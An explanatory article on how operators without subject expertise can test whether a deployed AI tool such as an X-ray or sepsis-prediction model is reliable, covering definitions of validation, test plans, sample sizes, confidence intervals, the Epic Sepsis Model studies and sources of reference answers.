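# How operators without subject expertise can test whether a deployed AI tool is reliable

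## Using an AI tool versus testing it

Many organisations run AI tools whose answers nobody on staff can judge. A small clinic without a radiologist uses software that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays. A city official sends out machine-translated letters in Spanish, which she cannot read. Both are operators, meaning they run a tool in their daily work but did not build it. They lack subject knowledge (also called domain expertise), which is knowledge of the field in which the tool gives its answers, here radiology or Spanish. People can use a tool well without subject knowledge. Testing whether it is reliable is a separate task with its own requirements, but operators can easily mistake months of smooth use for a test.

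Suppose a clinic has used an X-ray tool on 6,000 chest images over six months without a complaint. When the tool marks a spot, the clinic sends the image to an outside radiologist; when it marks nothing, the clinic archives the image. The manager, who cannot read an X-ray, has to decide whether to renew the contract. The six months show that the software fits the clinic's routine and that the radiologist can tolerate the number of false alarms, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the tool missed anything in the archived images.

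### Validation, verification and reliability

The standard definitions list what a claim of reliability has to contain. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Validation means showing by evidence that a tool meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Verification means showing that it meets its written specification, whether or not that specification suits the use. A supplier can verify an X-ray tool in its own offices, but validating it requires knowing what the clinic does with the answers. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, treats this need to know the use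 as the main difference between the two activities.

The six months of use provide little of what the definition of reliability requires beyond a period of time. The manager never wrote down what performance the clinic requires, kept no record of the conditions, and has a count of complaints instead of failures.

Pathology laboratories, which have much practical experience testing medical AI, use the words somewhat differently. The US federal rule for clinical laboratories, *Analytic Systems* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a laboratory that introduces an unmodified test cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to "verify" it. The laboratory must show on site that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range of results, and check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies a test or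 develops its own must "establish" the figures itself. This use of "verify" is still close to the ISO meaning, since the specification may be the manufacturer's, as the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology notes in *2.44 verification*.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) uses a different distinction, which Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*: clinical verification is a technical assessment on curated data in controlled conditions, and clinical validation is an end-to-end test in the working laboratory on real patient specimens. Technical staff may instead understand validation as tuning a model's settings during development, according to *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025). The definitions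 are still unsettled. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for organisations that build their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported, and asked reviewers to comment on its definitions of these terms.

A supplier can truthfully say "we validated it" without having tested anything relevant to the clinic. The manager learns more by asking which cases the supplier used, where the right answers came from, and what use the supplier intended. The clinic ultimately needs local validation, meaning validation with its own cases, equipment and users. Regulatory approval does not replace local validation, which Polit and colleagues hold is required even for FDA-cleared tools.

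### Why smooth use is weak evidence

Suppose that 60 of the clinic's 6,000 images show a nodule, a small spot in the lung that may be an early cancer. The tool marks 48 of them, along with 144 harmless shadows, so the radiologist receives 192 images and finds a nodule in one out of four. A much worse tool might mark only 30 of the nodules and 90 harmless shadows. The radiologist would then receive 120 images and again find a nodule in one out of four. The better tool misses 12 patients and the worse one misses 30, but the manager can't tell from the radiologist's results which tool the clinic has, because the manager doesn't know that there were 60 nodules to find.

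The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. It starts because a tool's output arrives without the correct answer. For a lung nodule, the answer comes from a later scan or a biopsy, perhaps at another hospital, and the report goes to the patient's doctor. The official with her translated letters has the same problem, because a recipient who misreads a deadline may never learn that the translation was at fault and has no reason to tell her.

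Errors also differ in how easily the clinic notices them. After a false alarm, the radiologist opens the image, finds nothing and says so. If the tool misses a disease, the clinic archives the image as it would a healthy patient's. Because the clinic follows up only the marked images, it gathers evidence about false alarms but none about misses.

Users also tend to notice and remember what fits their expectations, so an employee who thinks well of the tool recalls the nodule it caught in March and blames a strange result on a blurred image. Staff who trust a tool may start accepting its wrong answers (researchers call this overreliance), and they don't remember those answers as errors.

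Even an expert's experience has this weakness to some degree. Vidarshi Muthukumarana, a pathologist at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, works daily with a tool that sorts prostate biopsy slides by likelihood of cancer. In *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025), she says it "hasn't missed any cancers, at least for me". She can judge this far better than the clinic manager can, because she eventually examines every slide herself, including those the tool ranks low. But her experience covers only her own cases, and it would not reveal a cancer that both she and the tool overlooked.

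A lack of complaints, even over years, can also mean that people are ignoring the tool. The radiologist Judy Wawira Gichoya told Albert that physicians at Emory University largely ignored a model that alerted them to bleeding inside the skull. Many alerts were for patients already in the hospital, most of whom had probably just had surgery, so blood in the brain was expected.

Experience with a tool can still reveal some failures. Matthew Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that some are drastic and immediate, for instance when a hospital installs a new record system whose data format the model cannot handle. Staff notice because the problem occurs in almost every case. Six months without noticeable problems are therefore decent evidence against that sort of breakdown, but poor evidence against gradual drift. Drift is the general name for a change in the inputs, the surroundings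 or the tool itself that makes an earlier test result out of date. Hanna's examples of the gradual kind are minor variations in patients, stains or reagents.

### What a test adds

A tester chooses the cases, knows the right answers, keeps the conditions fixed and decides beforehand what counts as a pass, none of which happens in daily use.

The Galveston laboratory did much of this testing before putting its prostate tool into service. Harshwardhan Thaker, who heads the pathology department, and his colleagues picked 318 slides from their archive, 104 with cancer and 214 without. They made sure to include slides with only a little cancer, unusual variants, and benign tissue that mimics cancer. Thaker then reviewed every slide himself to confirm the original diagnosis. His diagnoses served as the reference answers (often called ground truth), which a tester treats as correct when scoring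 a tool. The tool rated each slide as having a high, medium or low probability of cancer. It gave a high rating to 95 of the 104 cancerous slides (91%) and to two of the 214 benign ones.

If only a high rating counts as an alert, the results look like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gives an alert | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| Tool gives no alert | 9 | 212 | 221 |
| Total | 104 | 214 | 318 |

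Four measures follow from these counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 95 of 104, or 91%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 212 of 214, or 99%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that have the condition: 104 of 318, or 33%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 95 of 97, or 98%.

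The laboratory reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%. Both figures are correct, but they use different thresholds. The specificity counts only high ratings as alerts, while the sensitivity also counts medium ratings, because the nine cancers not rated high were all rated medium. Muthukumarana looks at both medium and high slides when she sorts her cases in the morning, so she needs the specificity with medium ratings included, which Albert's article does not give. This probably did little harm in Galveston, where pathologists read every slide anyway. A clinic that archives whatever the tool leaves unmarked would have to choose one threshold and report both figures for it.

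The positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the cases tested. A third of the Galveston test slides contained cancer. If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, examined 10,000 slides of which only 100 contained cancer, it would flag about 91 of the cancers and about 93 of the 9,900 benign slides. Only about half of its flags would be correct, compared with 98% in the Galveston test. A supplier's figure from a test set with many cases of disease can therefore badly mislead an operator who mostly sees healthy people.

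The X-ray clinic can fill in only the top row of the table, because its radiologist sees every image with an alert but nobody checks the rest. The top row is enough to calculate the positive predictive value, so routine use provides that measure. The manager could also estimate specificity, since nearly all unmarked images in such a clinic come from people without a nodule. To estimate sensitivity, someone would have to look at images the tool left unmarked.

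CAP's *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, a 2019 teaching case, gives an example of a pass mark. A fictional laboratory tests a tool for cervical biopsies on 200 samples that its pathologists had already diagnosed. The medical director requires 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The tool reaches 96% sensitivity and 91% specificity for the most serious lesions, and 95% and 87% for dysplasia (abnormal cells that may develop into cancer). It passes, but its sensitivity for dysplasia is exactly the minimum. If the director had chosen the required sensitivity after seeing the results, 94% or 96% would have been as easy to defend as 95%, and the choice would have determined whether the tool passed.

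The right pass mark depends on what the tool is used for. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, advises laboratories to set their criteria in advance to suit the intended workflow. Screening may require high sensitivity, but too many false alarms lengthen the review and tire the reviewers. *High Time for Pathology AI* also ties evaluation to the specific use and lists the burden of false alerts among the things to measure.

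In the second half of the teaching case, the pathologists are highly satisfied with the tool and start looking at similar products. After many months, it labels a biopsy "benign reactive" although the cells suggest a herpes infection. The tool has only six categories, none of them for infections, and its answer is correct within those six. Months of use had not revealed this limit, and neither had the test, whose samples reflected the same six categories. CAP recommends testing with a wide variety of conditions for this reason. *Retrospective Validation* similarly warns that laboratories that see many small, low-grade tumours may find different error rates, because its test set included only four cancers of the lowest grade.

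An operator can also turn daily use into something close to a test. The tool runs in the background on incoming cases, and the institution collects data on its performance while nobody acts on its output. Polit and colleagues call this "silent prospective" deployment. To score the output, the institution needs diagnoses from a source other than the tool, for both flagged and unflagged cases. Unlike a hospital with pathologists, the X-ray clinic does not produce these diagnoses in its routine work.

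### Two kinds of missing knowledge

Only a pathologist could have confirmed the 318 diagnoses in Galveston or known which benign tissue looks like cancer, because both take subject knowledge. Someone who knows no pathology can still notice that the two headline figures rest on different thresholds, but this takes testing knowledge, which means knowing how to design, run and interpret a test. The clinic manager probably lacks both kinds of knowledge, but they don't have to come from the same person.

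The manager can contribute knowledge of how the tool will be used. NIST observes that end users know the specific requirements and context but lack the developers' technical insight, and that developers are unlikely to know how their model will be used. The manager knows how old the X-ray machine is, what sort of patients come in and how many referrals the radiologist will accept in a week. Whoever designs the test needs these facts to choose good cases and set the pass mark, and no outside expert will have them unless the manager passes them on.

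A survey by Chouvarda and colleagues offers some evidence that many subject experts do not know how to test the AI tools of their own field. It received 49 responses from participants in five EU-funded projects on AI for cancer imaging, 30 from technical staff and 19 from clinicians. Of the clinicians, 80% said they did not know how to do error analysis, which means going through a model's wrong answers to find out where and why it fails. Eight of the 19 did not know how to check new data before giving it to a model, and seven never tested a model on data from an outside source.

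Only nineteen clinicians took part, so 80% is about fifteen people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 91%. They were in fact volunteers from research projects, working on prototypes that no hospital was about to use. Chouvarda and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. However, these clinicians had joined projects devoted to AI, so they had more contact with its testing than most of their colleagues, and it would be surprising if the average radiologist knew more. The finding is enough to show that we can't assume a subject expert can test a tool, but it is far too weak to estimate how many cannot.

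People who know how to test a model don't always do so. Of the 30 technical respondents, 19 always did some form of error analysis, but a third did it only when time allowed or when the model performed badly. These respondents would leave errors unexamined in a model that appears to perform well, such as the clinic's X-ray tool after six months without a complaint.

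## Setting the conditions of a test and the number of cases

A test plan is a short document that states what a tool must do, under which conditions, and what result counts as a failure. The tester writes it before scoring any case, so that nobody can adjust the conditions to suit the result. The plan can also require the tester to review the tool's errors whatever the overall score.

A clinic manager can write much of the plan without being able to read an X-ray:

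| What the plan fixes | Example for the X-ray clinic | Does it need subject knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag lung nodules above a certain size, for referral | Yes, to decide which nodules matter |
| Population | Every adult the clinic X-rays, with no exclusions | Little; the manager knows who comes in |
| Input quality | Images from the clinic's own machine, blurred ones included | Only to decide which images nobody could read |
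| Alert threshold | The setting in daily use | Not to record it, but to weigh misses against false alarms |
| Moment of scoring | The tool's output before anyone has acted on the case | Little |
| Software version | Version number, settings and date | No |
| Users | The assistants who upload images and read the results | No |
| Unacceptable errors | Missing a nodule that any radiologist would see | Yes for medical harm, no for failures of routine |

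Several of these items can change the result, even though they look like paperwork. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models (the systems behind chatbots) with physicians on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in medically irrelevant ways. A score on tidy text is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle messages that patients type themselves. Similarly, if a supplier tests an X-ray tool only on sharp images, the score is a poor guide to how the tool will handle less sharp ones.

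The model version matters because suppliers often replace models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but the study limits its findings to the prompts, configurations, interfaces and period that it tested. An operator can record these details in a few minutes without medical training.

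Choosing a threshold takes more expertise. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), advises involving radiologists and other clinicians. It warns against a common formula, the Youden Index, because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which rarely suits a real clinic. It also notes that some approved tools have a threshold that users cannot change, so the manager should ask the supplier whether the threshold can be changed before planning a test around a different one.

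An average score can hide a rare error that matters more than all the others, so the plan should list such errors separately. The city official can write most of her list from the English originals because she knows which sentences require the recipient to do something. She can list a wrong deadline, a wrong sum or a missing "not" as unacceptable. Someone who reads Spanish then has to check the translations for these errors.

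### Who should write the criteria

When a tool produces free text, the tester has to break "a good answer" down into criteria, which are statements that a scorer can mark as true or false. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from subject experts, lay users and language models. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had once received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each worked on three tasks, such as recommending a breakfast cereal or giving a pupil a hint in algebra. They wrote criteria after reading only the task, then revised them after seeing three AI answers. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two steps.

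For the cereal task, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A language model generated a requirement for a "detailed assessment" of the added sugars and their potential impact.

The dietitian's version is the most useful to an operator because someone who knows nothing about nutrition can check it against the packet, even though they could not have written it. On weight loss, a language model's criterion was that the answer must advise against any potentially harmful diet plan, which a scorer can apply only if they know which plans are harmful. A dietitian named the ketogenic diet and intermittent fasting, and added two more diets after an AI answer recommended them. Specific criteria let an operator get subject knowledge from an expert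 once and reuse it on many answers.

Lay users mostly wrote criteria about layout, plain wording and cost, and none about diet safety. Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria on diet safety before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. The language models also started at 1.2 but added only 0.2. Dietitians often wanted the tool to ask follow-up questions before giving advice, but none of the language models' criteria included this.

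After seeing the answers, people added criteria for things that were missing or wrong, but they also began to require features that the answers happened to have. The language models did little besides the latter. One model's criteria called for the answer to explain the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and review outputs later if the budget allows. They suggest collecting lay users' criteria during usability testing and using language models to check that an answer covers what the task asked for. Criteria written early can hold up well. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team whose teaching experts made no major structural changes to their criteria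 after trying the chatbot.

The study by Szymanski and colleagues is small, and its models date from August 2024 and were given minimal instructions. Current models, asked to follow a named professional guideline, would probably write more specific criteria. The researchers also did not test whether the experts' criteria lead to more reliable scores. Still, a lay operator who writes the criteria alone is likely to leave out safety, and the study provides no evidence that a language model would reliably add it.

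### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool, shows how much a test result can depend on the conditions of the test. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill, and doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has it. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, a US company whose patient-record software many hospitals use, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

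Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the team examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the alerts were correct. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

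Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Epic had calculated correctly, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores that flagged a patient after a clinician had acted.

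The timing of a prediction matters because an order for antibiotics is a clue that the patient may have sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate in that study if the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when doctors already suspected it. A manager without medical training could have asked Epic whether its scores came before or after treatment, though choosing the right definition of sepsis requires a physician.

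Epic (2021) publicised a more favourable independent study, in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. This and the Michigan result can both be true, since a hospital that organises its staff around an alert may treat people faster even if the alert ranks patients poorly. The plan therefore has to state whether the test measures accuracy or benefit to patients.

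The patient population also made a difference, so a hospital could not have relied on a neighbouring hospital's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the external tests of the Epic sepsis model's first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of its eleven results came from one study of nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, the highest share of the nine. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

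Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. A company spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies Patel and colleagues reviewed mostly concern first-generation models, and that Epic advises local validation. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

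Each health system still has to set its own threshold for the improved version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. The first would catch far fewer cases if it used the second's threshold. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis.

The cases a test excludes also affect its result. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed would lower the tool's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

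The way of counting can decide a test's result, even with the same patients and software. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that ran the second version without local adjustment. When they took the highest relevant score for each stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after one fires. Simulating this lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance.

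Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by stay overstates the model's performance, because the tester uses the time sepsis began to choose which scores count. They accept that neither method is right for every purpose. A hospital that puts a patient on a watch list once per stay might reasonably score by stay, but the hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who has to answer each alert experiences. The drop was smaller in the four systems that had adjusted the model, where scoring individual predictions over a 12-hour window gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85. The operator knows better than an outside statistician how staff will use the alerts, so she should have a say in how the test counts them.

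### Testing the tool together with its users

A tool may do well when tested alone and poorly when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

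When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them relevant, and users were not good at picking the right ones.

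Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any of its conditions matched the doctors' list, so listing more conditions gave more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For the course of action, models and participants could choose only one of five options, and the gap between them was much smaller, though still more than 12 percentage points.

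All three models are also now more than two years old, and the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. More recent tests of models without live users suggest that at least one cause persists. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations in which patients reveal their symptoms step by step. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so in only 33.5% of cases, even with instructions describing the task. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this stage because they give the model a case that somebody has already organized.

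Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. An operator therefore cannot rely on a simulation to show how her own staff or customers will do. She can, however, divide the work as this experiment did, with a few experts writing the cases and answers once and ordinary users doing the rest.

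### How many cases

Choosing and counting cases takes no knowledge of radiology or Spanish. The clinic manager can export a list of all images from the past year and have a spreadsheet pick some at random. The most recent 500 might all come from the flu season, and staff who pick by hand will tend to choose memorable ones. The manager should also take only one image per patient, because two images of the same lungs are almost the same case. In Wong and colleagues' data, half the patients at the Michigan site had 93 or more sepsis scores each, so a tester who counted every score as a case would greatly exaggerate the sample size.

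The manager does not know how many patients have a nodule. Suppose a radiologist suggests planning for a prevalence of 2%, which means a random sample of 500 images would contain about ten with a nodule. A radiologist, who may also make some errors, reads all 500 and finds ten with a nodule, nine of which the tool flagged. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but with so few nodules, chance can greatly affect this figure.

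If a tool catches nine out of ten nodules in a test, the 95% binomial confidence interval for its sensitivity, the share of all nodules it would catch, runs from about 55% to 99.7%. At the lower limit, a tool would catch nine or more out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, it would catch nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a tool that misses almost half of all nodules from one that misses almost none.

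More cases narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Images with a nodule | Flagged by the tool | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random images needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% | 500 |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% | 10,000 |

This formula gives the approximate number of true cases needed for a desired margin: 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin², where p is the expected sensitivity. For a margin of 5 percentage points around 90%, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 images with a nodule. At 2% prevalence, the clinic would need about 6,900 random images, or about seven months' worth. The formula is only for planning. With ten cases, it would give an interval of 71% to 109%, and sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. When reporting results, the manager should instead use an online calculator for the "exact"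 or "Clopper-Pearson" interval.

The same 500 images measure false alarms much more precisely than misses. About 490 of them show no nodule, and if the tool leaves 441 of these unflagged, the interval for its specificity runs from about 87% to 93%. When a condition is rare, random samples usually measure false alarms well but misses poorly.

The manager can apply a pass mark more strictly by passing the tool only if the lower limit of the interval is above the mark. If the clinic requires a sensitivity of 80%, nine out of ten would fail under this rule because the interval includes values far below 80%. The Galveston laboratory's 95 high ratings among 104 cancers have an interval of roughly 84% to 96%, so they would pass at 80% but not at 90%.

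### When a test finds no errors

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. If a tool fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a Spanish speaker checks 100 random letters for the city official and finds no serious mistranslations, up to about 3% of letters may still contain one, which could mean 600 letters a year in a city that sends 20,000.

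The number of cases that matters is the number in which the error could have occurred. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models on 300 patient messages. The best configurations never severely underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. But only 26 of the messages were emergencies, so a model could still make this error in up to about 11% of emergencies. The study calls the result encouraging rather than a guarantee of safety. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because choosing the best of several configurations on the same cases favors those that were lucky. An operator who compares three suppliers this way should test the winner again on new cases.

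The rule of three is useful for checking the X-ray clinic's archive. In the earlier example, the tool marked 192 of 6,000 images, 48 of them with a nodule, and the clinic archived the other 5,808. Suppose a radiologist reads 300 random images from the archive and finds no nodule. By the rule of three, the rate of missed nodules could still be as high as 1%, or 58 in the whole archive. The tool would then have caught only 48 of 106 nodules, a sensitivity of 45%. In the example, the tool actually missed 12 nodules, and a random sample of 300 images would include none of them more than half the time.

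To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the tool would have to detect every nodule in a sample of about 30. A tool with a true sensitivity of 95% would do this only about a fifth of the time, so even a good tool would usually fail. A small test can therefore lead operators to reject a good tool as easily as to accept a bad one.

### Prevalence and enriched samples

Random samples contain so few true cases that testers often enrich the sample by adding cases known to have the condition. If half the images showed a nodule, the manager would need 276 images instead of 6,900 to reach 138 true cases. Klontzas and colleagues report that, for this reason, studies for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%.

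Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from an enriched sample to daily use if the cases in it are typical. The positive predictive value does not, as the Galveston figures showed, but anyone who knows the local prevalence can recalculate it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, then 90% of its flags will be correct in a sample where half the cases have the condition, but only about 16% will be correct at 2% prevalence. At that prevalence, 10,000 images would produce 180 correct flags and 980 false ones. Klontzas and colleagues give a real example, a tool approved in both Europe and the United States that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, but in a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot,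 63% of its alerts would be false.

Other measures can make a tool look better than it is when the condition is rare. At 2% prevalence, a tool that never flags anyone is 98% accurate. The share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition can also be high even when the tool misses many cases. In the four health systems that tested the second Epic model, this share was between 97% and 99% at thresholds that missed 40% of the sepsis cases. A manager who sees either figure in a brochure should ask for the tool's sensitivity and the number of true cases in the test.

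The extra cases have to come from a source that didn't rely on the tool, such as a hospital that diagnosed patients without it. The clinic has a file of nodules confirmed by its outside radiologist, but the radiologist saw only images that the tool had marked. A test on that file would therefore give a sensitivity of 100%, whatever the tool had missed. Nodules in the hospital cases may be larger and easier to see than those in a small clinic, which would make the tool seem more sensitive than it is. A radiologist has to judge whether the mix of cases is realistic.

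The manager can avoid this problem by sampling marked and unmarked images separately. The radiologist has already read all 192 marked images, and now reads 1,000 random images from the unmarked archive. If two of these show a nodule, the 5,808 unmarked images probably contain about 12. The tool would then have marked 48 of about 60 nodules, an estimated sensitivity of 80%. This estimate is still very uncertain. The archive could plausibly contain anywhere from 2 to about 40 missed nodules, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 96%. But the images come from the clinic's own patients, and the radiologist has to read only 1,000 more images instead of almost 6,000.

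### Subgroups

A good average can hide poor results for some patients. Tuttle and colleagues found that the second Epic model had a sensitivity of 62% overall but only 35% in patients under 34. That group had 7,647 hospital stays but only 54 cases of sepsis, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 23% to 49%, though all of it is below the overall figure.

The alert threshold is probably the reason. The model ranked these younger patients well, with an AUC of 0.87, as good as for the whole sample. But their scores were lower, and most of those who developed sepsis never reached the alert level of 25. Patients over 69 had the opposite problem, with a sensitivity of 67% but false alerts in almost a third of the stays without sepsis. A hospital that checked only the AUC for the younger group would not have noticed that its alerts missed most of their sepsis cases.

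An operator can define many subgroups without help, such as those based on age, sex, site, machine, or type of letter. Others, such as nodules hidden behind the heart, require subject knowledge. The operator should name the few subgroups that matter most in the plan before the test begins. If someone checks 20 subgroups afterwards, on average one will have a 95% interval that misses the true value by chance.

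Each subgroup needs enough true cases of its own. If the clinic has two X-ray machines with equal numbers of patients and wants a margin of 5 points for each, it needs 138 nodules per machine, or about 13,800 random images in total. A small clinic can't collect that many alone within a year. It could enrich the sample for each machine or pool its cases with those of similar clinics, but AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals, so there is reason to look at each clinic's results before combining them.

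## Where the right answers come from

Every calculation so far has relied on reference answers, which the clinic manager can't supply. They are the part of a test that depends most on subject knowledge, and usually the most expensive part. The manager still has to choose a source for the answers, and each source has its own weaknesses:

| Source | Example | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
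| One expert | A radiologist reads every image | One reading per case | One person's habits and slips count as correct |
| A panel | Three radiologists read separately, then settle their differences | Several readings per case, plus meetings | Members share blind spots, and the final answer hides their doubts |
| A later outcome | A biopsy, or a repaid loan | Little extra work, but a long wait | The outcome exists only for some cases |
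| Cases built to have a known answer | A lung scan with an artificial nodule added | Work to build, little to reuse | The cases may be easier or stranger than real ones |

### Experts and panels

The simplest way to get the right answers is to ask one expert. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) illustrates the drawback using bone marrow samples, which specialists assess with slightly different versions of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down. If a laboratory scores a tool against one specialist, the score partly reflects how well the tool imitates that person. The same radiologist may also assess the same image differently on a second reading (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, *Position*, 2026).

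A panel removes some of these errors. If three experts are each right in 90% of cases and err independently, their majority vote is right in about 97%. Real panels gain less because experts often make mistakes on the same cases, such as a faint nodule that is hard for everyone to see. In a US study of 240 breast biopsies, three internationally recognised pathologists diagnosed each case separately before settling on a reference diagnosis. The laboratory magazine CLP reported that all three had initially agreed in only 75% of cases.

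Percentage agreement can mislead when a condition is rare. Two radiologists who each marked a random 2% of images would agree on about 96% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the image. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found no such statistic in 26 of them. Caban picked the papers by hand, so the share in the whole field may differ.

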